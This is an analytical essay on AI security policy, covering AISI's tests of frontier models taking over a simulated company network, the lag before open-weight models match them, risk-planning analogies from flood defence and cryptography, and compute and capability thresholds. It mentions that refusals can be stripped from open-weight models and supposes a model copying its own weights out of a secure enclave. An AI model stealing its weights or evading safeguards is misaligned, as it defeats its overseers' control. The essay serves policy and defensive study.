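*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft SP 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It uses the differences in hardware, software and storage to identify threats and possible solutions. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related project, so attacks that involve bribing an employee or tampering with a chip before delivery are largely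 outside its scope. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 and plans to base later guidelines on the analysis.

### Skill and sophistication come apart

In both scales, skill, resources and sophisticated methods rise together. A person with general computer skills and little money appears only at the levels with simple attacks. That was reasonable as long as sophisticated attacks required skilled people. If an AI model can do the skilled work, an attacker needs only a motive, some money and access to the model, and no row of the table describes that attacker.

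Suppose 10,000 people want to disrupt a water company and 1 in 100 of them has the skills for a sophisticated attack. The company faces 100 capable attackers. If AI raises that share to 1 in 10, the company faces 1,000, even though nobody has become more hostile and the most skilled attackers are no better than before. A company that chose level 2 because sophisticated attackers were rare would have to reconsider that choice.

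AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, measures how much of this work models can do alone. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

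AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3.

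Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But there is other evidence that the later version was stronger, because it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never finished it. A company that assessed only the first version would have underestimated the later one, which had the same name.

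### What a simulated network cannot show

AISI's network is an easier target than a well-run company's network. It deliberately contains a route to the end, nobody is watching for intruders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says its results apply to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and that it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended ones.

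The lack of defenders matters especially because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure alerts the defenders with probability *d*, after which they remove the attacker for good. If attempts are independent and the attacker never gives up, the chance of eventual success is

P = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With no defenders, *d* is zero and any model that sometimes succeeds will succeed eventually. If half of all failures raise the alarm, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding before the alarm is raised. At three in ten the chance is 46%, and at six in ten it is 75%. Monitoring is therefore very effective against a model that usually fails, but becomes much less useful as models become reliable.

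The test can also understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would do better with a higher limit, and attackers can set their own. An attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the $1,000 available to RAND's weakest attacker would pay for 11 attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished the chain, but the price shows that an attacker's budget is a poor measure of how much skilled work it can buy.

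*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from an experiment in which 157 people were set hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical experience, which suggests that novices may gain more.

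The trial is good evidence that skill still mattered with the models of 2025, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because it ended in January, before any model had finished The Last Ones. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and an attacker can often remove refusals from a model whose weights are public. The safest reading is that most novices in 2025 still needed skill to do sophisticated work with AI, and that by mid-2026 AI had begun to remove that need for attacks on poorly defended networks.

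### How long defenders have

When only a few companies have a dangerous capability, they can monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model. Once someone publishes the weights of a model with that capability, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. AISI describes the time between these two stages as preparation time for defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after the first developer achieves it, so restrictions cannot hold indefinitely and society should use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

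AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this interval. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short cyber tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The gap for models from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability after the same delay.

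The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It finished 1 of 10 attempts, which made it far less reliable than the best closed models, which finished 6 and 7 of 10. The length of the buffer therefore depends on whether defenders are worried about the first occasional success or about a dependable tool.

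Some defences fit within four to seven months. CIP-007, a security standard for North America's main power grid, has long given operators 35 days to assess a new software patch and another 35 to install it or write a dated plan to reduce the risk, about 10 weeks in total. Hospitals have sometimes taken longer. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack 59 days before the attack struck in May 2017, yet WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office.

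Changes to buildings, equipment and staffing take longer than the buffer between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The NRC gave nuclear plants 18 months to meet the 2003 threat, and that period began only after the agency had decided what the new threat was. With a buffer of four to seven months, a similar programme that started on the day a new capability appeared would finish about a year after the capability became widely available. A hospital that must replace a scanner its manufacturer no longer patches faces a similar delay.

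The buffer also helps only defenders who can use it. AISI assumes that defenders have access to the most capable closed models and can look for their own weaknesses first, but a small water company may have neither the access nor the staff. AISI advises organisations to install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep detailed logs. These measures are sensible and quick to adopt, but AISI cannot compel anyone to follow its advice.

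### Whether to write the assumption down

If attackers can change this quickly, a written list of threats may do more harm than good. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this case about AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the authors speak only for themselves. They reviewed five company safety policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that each company listed the dangers it could foresee and set thresholds for them. None estimated the total risk, which would include dangers nobody had thought of.

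Collman and his co-authors think readers take such a list as a claim that everything important is on it. They argue that poor understanding of a danger is a reason to assign it more uncertainty, not to leave it out. Anthropic, for example, said in its policy that it did not yet understand the risk from highly persuasive models well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk.

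They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, failing to detect it, and failing to protect against it. If each chance is 5%, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A company that reports only how well its safeguards work would count only the last 5% and miss most of the total.

The paper's criticism of the policies is largely persuasive, although OpenAI has since rewritten the version it reviewed. Its remedy is harder to apply because nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of overlooking something. A company under commercial pressure could choose a small number and appear rigorous. The paper accepts that early estimates may be guesses, but argues that publishing them at least gives critics something to challenge.

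Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors write assumptions down for a different reason. Bad assumptions can cause accidents, so engineers need to state their assumptions clearly enough for others to dispute them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its specification. The failures arose earlier, when people decided what the specification had to cover. In the paper's example, the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, engineers had not properly dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

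A design basis also makes an endless set of possibilities manageable, as choosing a worst pipe break does for a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies for focusing their commitments on extreme scenarios without explaining how the scenarios were chosen. They admit that the method is harder to apply to AI, because the dangers vary in so many ways that a few worst cases may not cover them.

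Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience within the design basis from resilience beyond it, where designers prepare for events that they had dismissed as incredible or never imagined. Collman and his co-authors object to lists that make no provision for anything outside them, so the two positions are closer than they appear. It is still better to state the assumed attacker, because others can then criticise the assumption. GAO could criticise the NRC's choice of weapons only because the NRC had made a list. But the statement should also include the attackers it excludes, the reason for excluding them and who is responsible if they appear.

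Resilience usually depends on recovery, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can recover a lost secret. Protection of model weights beyond the design basis therefore has to work before the theft is complete. The limited connections in the level 5 draft are one example. Copying one terabyte of weights out of the enclave at one megabit per second takes about 93 days, whether the thief is a student, a spy agency or the model itself. This delay only helps if someone notices the theft before the copying finishes.

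## Designing for a hazard that grows: flood defences and cryptography

Engineers usually describe a flood by its *return period*, the average number of years between floods at least that high. In any one year, the water has a 1% chance of exceeding the 100-year flood level. Dutch engineers have designed dykes for a 10,000-year flood.

A wall that holds back the 100-year flood and nothing higher is less safe than it sounds, because it has to stand for a long time. Let *pₜ* be the chance of a higher flood in year *t*. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is

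P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With every pₜ at 1%, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

### Why a return period needs a stable climate

The 100-year flood keeps the same height only if the odds of flooding stay the same from year to year. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) called this assumption stationarity, the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an "unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable for water projects, which have to last for decades. They put world spending on these projects at over half a trillion dollars a year.

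Suppose the yearly chance of a flood above the wall starts at 1% and doubles every 25 years. The chance of at least one such flood in 50 years is then about 66%. Over the first ten years the chance is 10.8%, compared with 9.6% if the yearly chance stayed at 1%, so the owner would hardly notice a difference. By the fiftieth year the yearly chance is nearly 4%, and the old 100-year flood has become roughly a 26-year flood. Most of the extra risk comes late, after decades in which the wall seemed adequate.

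Some climatologists redefined the return period to account for the trend. They took the 100-year level to be the one that will be exceeded once, on average, over the next 100 years. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, point out that this definition always implies a chance of about 63% (1 − 1/e) of at least one exceedance during the century, so a designer cannot use it to specify a lower risk, even where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Others kept the average waiting time until the first exceedance, but that depends on conditions after the structure has gone. In one of Rootzén and Katz's examples, the average wait is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 if it stops when the dyke reaches the end of its planned service.

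### Setting the risk for a whole service life

Rootzén and Katz's alternative starts with choosing the years the structure will be in use and the acceptable chance of failure over that whole period. The *design life level* is the height that the water has exactly that chance of exceeding at least once during those years. To find it, an engineer estimates the probability Gₜ(x) that the water stays below height *x* in each year *t*, multiplies the yearly probabilities together, and finds the *x* at which the product equals one minus the acceptable chance of failure.

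They illustrate this with an imaginary dyke, where the typical height of the year's worst flood and the spread around it both grow by 0.2% of their 2015 values every year.

| Years in service | Accepted chance of flooding | Height needed if 2015 conditions last | Height needed with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 10.9 m | 11.5 m |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 14.4 m | 15.2 m |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 10.9 m | 12.6 m |
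| 2065–2114 | 1% | 14.4 m | 16.6 m |

By the same equations, a dyke built to 10.9 metres would have about a 6.5% chance of flooding in the first period and about 10% in the second, although its owner would believe the chance was 5% in both.

The total risk for the whole period can hide a higher risk in its final years. For Fort Collins in Colorado, Rootzén and Katz estimated that the chance of a winter in which the temperature never falls below 24°F was negligible for 2021 and 2.1% for 2100. They therefore suggest a second measure that limits the risk in the worst single year. To keep the risk within 1 in 1,000 in every year up to 2064, the dyke would need to be 12.0 metres high.

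The method needs a good estimate of the trend, which even a long record may not provide. Rootzén and Katz used 75 years of winter rainfall data from Manjimup in Western Australia to calculate a 50-year design level of 121 millimetres in a day, with a standard error of 36. The trend there was towards less rain, so a design that ignored it would have been too cautious. The shape of the trend is also uncertain, because a straight line and a curve can fit past data almost equally well and then diverge. Some engineers have preferred to keep the old calculation and add a safety factor. Rootzén and Katz reply that an explicit estimate of risk is the better guide because climate trends are likely to accelerate, but they have no general rule for how much to allow for uncertainty in the model. One of their suggestions is to plan at the design stage how to strengthen a structure later.

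British engineers now do some of this. The Bridgwater Tidal Barrier in Somerset has a 1-in-200-year standard and is meant to protect the area until at least 2125, according to The Construction Index's *Stemming the rising tide* (2026). If the annual chance of a 1-in-200-year flood stayed constant, the chance of at least one in a century would be 39%. In a recent cost review, the project team cut the height of the towers from about 25 metres to 15, on condition that the barrier could still be adapted to a changing climate.

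### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood planners have taken the idea of later modification furthest. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, published a plan for how the defences should change as the sea rises. The planners began with many options and were left with four after ruling out those that cost too much, did too little or harmed shipping and wildlife (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). Each of the four is a *pathway*, a sequence of measures with decision points, and the method is called adaptive pathways.

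The Environment Agency decided in advance how high the Thames defences must be in each phase. When the forecast changes, it keeps those heights and moves the dates by which builders must reach them, as *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains. If the forecast changes a great deal, it can switch to another pathway. This means the agency does not have to redo the whole design for each new sea-level projection.

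The Environment Agency decides when to move a date by watching ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990.

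The number of closures is the most useful of these indicators because it has a clearly justified limit. Operators close the barrier when a forecast tide would overtop the walls upstream. By early 2021 they had done so nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, and the agency considers 50 a year the most the barrier can handle reliably. Raising the upstream walls reduces the number of closures because more tides can pass safely. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, repeatedly simulated future closures with different tides, surges, river flows and forecasting errors. Partly because of their results, the agency brought the deadline for raising the walls forward from 2065 to 2050.

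Decision points come well before the measures are needed. The Thames Barrier's successor has to be working by 2070. The 2012 plan gave officials until 2050 to choose it, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved that date to 2040 to leave time for planning and approval. It also kept every option open until then, because the options now differed less in their costs and benefits.

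That timetable may already be too slow. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build. Counting back 30 years from 2070 gives 2040, the date in the plan, but counting back from 2060 gives 2030, and from 2050 gives 2020. The same report put closures at 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the walls that are supposed to keep closures below that number.

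The monitoring worked, detecting the faster rise and helping the agency bring one deadline forward by 15 years and another by 10. But construction still takes as long as it did before. An adaptive plan fails if a worse forecast brings a deadline forward by more years than the planners have to spare, and a plan that waits as long as possible before committing money leaves few spare years by design.

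### Keys that must outlast the attacker

Cryptographers also plan for a growing hazard, in their case attackers whose computing power increases. A *key* is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. If the computing power that attackers can afford doubles every 18 months, one extra bit offsets 18 months of that growth.

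In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), the cryptographers Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned this into a timetable. They assumed that the 56-bit keys of the American Data Encryption Standard gave adequate commercial protection in 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The key length needed in year *y* is then

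bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10),

which grows by about 0.77 bits a year. It gives 78 bits for 2010, 93 for 2030 and 109 for 2050. A company whose contracts must stay secret until 2050 should therefore encrypt them with at least 109 bits today, though about 90 would stop a present-day attacker. As with the design life level, the user has to state how long the protection must last.

NIST, the US standards institute, attaches end dates to *security strengths* for a similar purpose. A method has 112 bits of strength if the best known attack on it takes about as much work as trying 2¹¹² keys. For many methods, the strength is far lower than the key length. RSA, which protects much internet traffic, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Factoring is much quicker than trying every key, so a 2,048-bit RSA key has only about 112 bits of strength.

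### When the attacker changes method

Longer keys protect against an attacker who runs the same attack faster. A large quantum computer would attack RSA and the other common public-key methods differently, by solving the mathematical problems they rest on, and a somewhat longer key would not help. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. The public-key methods need replacements built on different mathematics, and NIST published the first three standards for these in August 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST believes its approved symmetric methods, in which both parties share one secret key, will still be strong enough at 128 bits.

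The US government has set and reset the deadlines for changing over.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets 2035 as the goal for federal systems |
| June 2026 | A new order gives the most sensitive federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace the methods that set up shared keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures |
| October 2026 | NIST's final road map deprecates the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 |
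| December 2026 | NIST promises a faster timetable but gives no dates |

An organisation may keep using a "deprecated" method if it has assessed the risk and accepts it, but it may not use a "disallowed" one (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The road map is stricter than its first draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). In that draft, only the 112-bit versions were deprecated after 2030, while stronger ones kept full approval until 2035, according to a copy of its table from NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry. The final version drops this distinction, which makes sense against faster ordinary computers but much less against a quantum one.

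NIST says that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. At that pace, the standards published in August 2024 would reach full use between 2034 and 2044. The new deadlines "leave little margin", according to the final road map, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called 2031 "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

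Attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a code-breaking computer. Suppose that a record must stay secret for *x* years and its owner needs *y* years to replace the encryption. The owner is already late if the computer arrives in fewer than *x* + *y* years. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs 10 to change its systems is safe only if the computer is at least 30 years away.

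Thirty-seven days after its road map became final, NIST announced that it would speed it up. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 2 December three US government bodies acknowledged that discoveries by AI companies had implications for cryptographic systems in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. NIST reviewed research by Anthropic, reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards, and said that it would reassess how much longer the old methods could stay in use. Lenstra and Verheul could project the growth of computing power decades ahead because it was steady, but nobody had a comparable trend for the research that prompted NIST's change.

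Cryptographers prepare for such surprises by making the vulnerable part easy to replace, which they call *crypto agility*. NIST issued an updated paper on it in June 2026. A program that uses a separate library to encrypt its data can switch methods when the library does, but a device with one method fixed in its hardware may have to be thrown away. The road map also allows organisations to use an old and a new method together, which NIST compares to two padlocks on one door. An attacker then has to break both, so a flaw in the newer method's mathematics does not expose the data while the older method is still secure.

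### Applying the methods to AI

Calculating a design life level requires a trend in the hazard. AI has one, but it is poorly suited to the purpose because the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the period measured. Over a two-year service life, METR's doubling time since 2019 gives about 13-fold growth in time horizons, and its doubling time since 2024 gives nearly 300-fold growth. The floods in Rootzén and Katz's example grow by only 10% in half a century. An engineer can allow for an error in that trend by adding a metre to the dyke, but no ordinary allowance covers the difference between 13-fold and 300-fold growth.

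A safety standard also needs a service life. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can set one, because it can withdraw the model on a chosen date. It can then calculate how many years of service keep the total risk within an accepted limit. If a safeguard's chance of failure is fixed at 1% a year, a total limit of 5% allows five years. If the chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, the limit allows only two. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't set a withdrawal date, since people who have copies can use them indefinitely. Unless the yearly chance of serious misuse falls towards zero, the total chance approaches certainty over time.

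Adaptive pathways suit AI better, because planners can move a date without having known the trend in advance. Some safeguards are also quick to change, like the parts of an agile system. A developer can change a filter or tighten the rules for opening an account within days, but a secure data centre takes years to build. The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues starts with the slowest measures, so that companies can reach full protection soon after deciding to. This is close to how the Thames planners work, and it does not depend on knowing the year the threat will arrive.

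AI lacks a scale that connects what people measure with the harm they fear. For flood defences, physical models relate warming to sea level, with a range of error, and a higher sea raises the storm tides that reach the walls. In cryptography, one more bit doubles the work of a key search, though this holds only for the best known attack, as the events of December 2026 showed. There is no agreed rule for how a doubling of the time horizon changes the number or severity of attacks. Even within one test, the size of an improvement depends on what is counted. On AISI's simulated company network, the average number of steps completed rose by little more than a third between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, while complete takeovers went from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

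The missing scale matters most for deciding when to act. The Environment Agency can justify its limit of 50 closures by the hours that maintenance crews need. An AI developer can track a dozen indicators just as carefully and still have no comparable reason to act at one value instead of another. Companies and legislators have had to set thresholds by judgement, mostly using either an amount of training computation or a written description of what a model can do.

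## Fixed thresholds of compute and capability, and how they go out of date

A fixed threshold lets developers know before a project starts whether new duties will follow. It also applies equally to competitors, and outsiders can check who has crossed it. A compute threshold has all these advantages. A threshold based on a written description of what a model can do is more closely tied to the harm people fear, but two honest testers may disagree about whether a model meets it.

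### What the legal thresholds trigger

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties, or change the threshold itself.

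California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while lawmakers still know too little to write detailed rules. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

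Developers can work out in advance which side of a line they will be on. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European line and below the Californian one.

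An outsider who knows what hardware a company has can check the order of magnitude of its training compute. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 289 days to reach 10²⁶. A company with a few hundred such chips could not have reached either threshold in a month.

### Errors in both directions

As training budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. A developer that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP today and quadruples its compute every year will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 1.7 years (ln 10 / ln 4). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with enough staff to examine only ten models closely would need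 another criterion for choosing which ones.

Meanwhile, better model designs, data and training methods reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ,

and it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years. At 3-fold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. At 6-fold, it takes about 1.3 years. An ability that first appears in a model at California's threshold would then be within reach of developers below both thresholds, who have none of these duties.

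*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly reduction of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill could be different.

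Individual models can differ greatly from the average. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months after Llama 3.1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the formula above, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. Its developers reported that it beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests they chose, yet the European threshold covers only Llama 3.1. Two models are too few to show a trend, but anyone who relies on the threshold to catch the most capable models should expect more such cases.

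Moving the threshold cannot correct both errors. Raising it excludes hundreds of unremarkable models but also misses more of the dangerous models that were trained efficiently, and lowering it does the reverse. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would suit a regulator concerned mainly with unfamiliar abilities at the frontier. It would work poorly for a danger that stays the same, such as a novice making a known pathogen, because the threshold would eventually rise above models that could help a novice do this.

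### Computation spent after training

Both laws count further training, such as reinforcement learning, towards the total, but not the computation from users running the finished model. Yet a model often does much better on hard problems if it can reason for longer or work as several copies at once.

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, one attempt at AISI's simulated company network, with its limit of 100 million tokens, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 1/500,000 of the European threshold, so adding it to the training total would make almost no difference. Yet Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. A regulator would instead have to ask what the model can do when someone spends a given amount on running it.

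Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

### The case for a cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using the thresholds as a first step, to decide which models deserve a closer look. They argue that training compute correlates with ability and risk, and that regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. But they think regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, because that requires testing the model itself.

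This defence fits the Californian law well, since the law mostly requires information. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork. The defence is weaker for models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but the developer has no duty to notify it, so the Commission must first learn of the model some other way.

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers models that meet the legal definitions, including the compute thresholds. The company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not require a model to meet those definitions, so it would apply to a dangerous model trained with little compute. OpenAI can also change that policy whenever it likes.

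In November 2026, the company suggested a different measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed, proposes shared capability thresholds for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base them on *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

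perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, for each of *n* tokens. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity deals with the efficiency problem, because a model that predicts equally well after a tenth of the computation gets the same score. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. A perplexity threshold would lose the best feature of a compute threshold, which is that outsiders can check it, and would still miss much of what a model gains after it has learned to predict text.

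### What companies' capability thresholds describe

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger it tracks. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, has thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic sets thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. The table paraphrases what the three companies wrote about misuse. A *zero-day exploit* is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

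| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process without human help | Creates zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
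| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, first level | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, second level | Significantly helps expert teams to make and use new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | None |

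Anthropic's policies of 2024 and 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation but put off setting a threshold. The thresholds in the February 2026 version no longer mention cyber operations. Six months after that version, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the top level of its own cyber scale. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and can restrict a model because of them. But it has not committed to act when a model reaches a stated level of cyber ability, so outsiders have no level to hold it to.

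The definitions also go out of date at different rates. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is fixed, but what counts as "hardened" depends on the defences in use at the time. When a model finds flaws in a browser and the browser's makers fix them, the next attacker faces a harder target, so the same model could fall back below the Critical level. Google DeepMind's wording depends even more on the outside world, because the harm a model adds depends on who is attacking and how well their targets can cope.

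Thresholds with similar wording can also be tied to very different levels of harm. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word. But the Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same capability threshold can hardly be right for both. OpenAI apparently chose a recognisable step in capability and attached two different harms to it.

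### When tests stop giving an answer

Nobody can measure "meaningful help to novices" directly before a release, so companies use substitute tests and choose in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds" and often bases them on how well human experts perform.

These tests are much better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that has it passes their test 99% of the time, and one that lacks it passes 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.3%, and the testers can report that it is below the threshold. If it passes, the chance rises to 71%, which is worrying but not proof that it has the ability.

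Now suppose that models have improved in general, and 95% of those without the dangerous ability also pass. A pass then raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. The test has become *saturated*, meaning that nearly every new model does so well on it that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Testers could once show that a model was below the threshold, but now they cannot rule out that it has reached it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework acknowledges that some tests can help to rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

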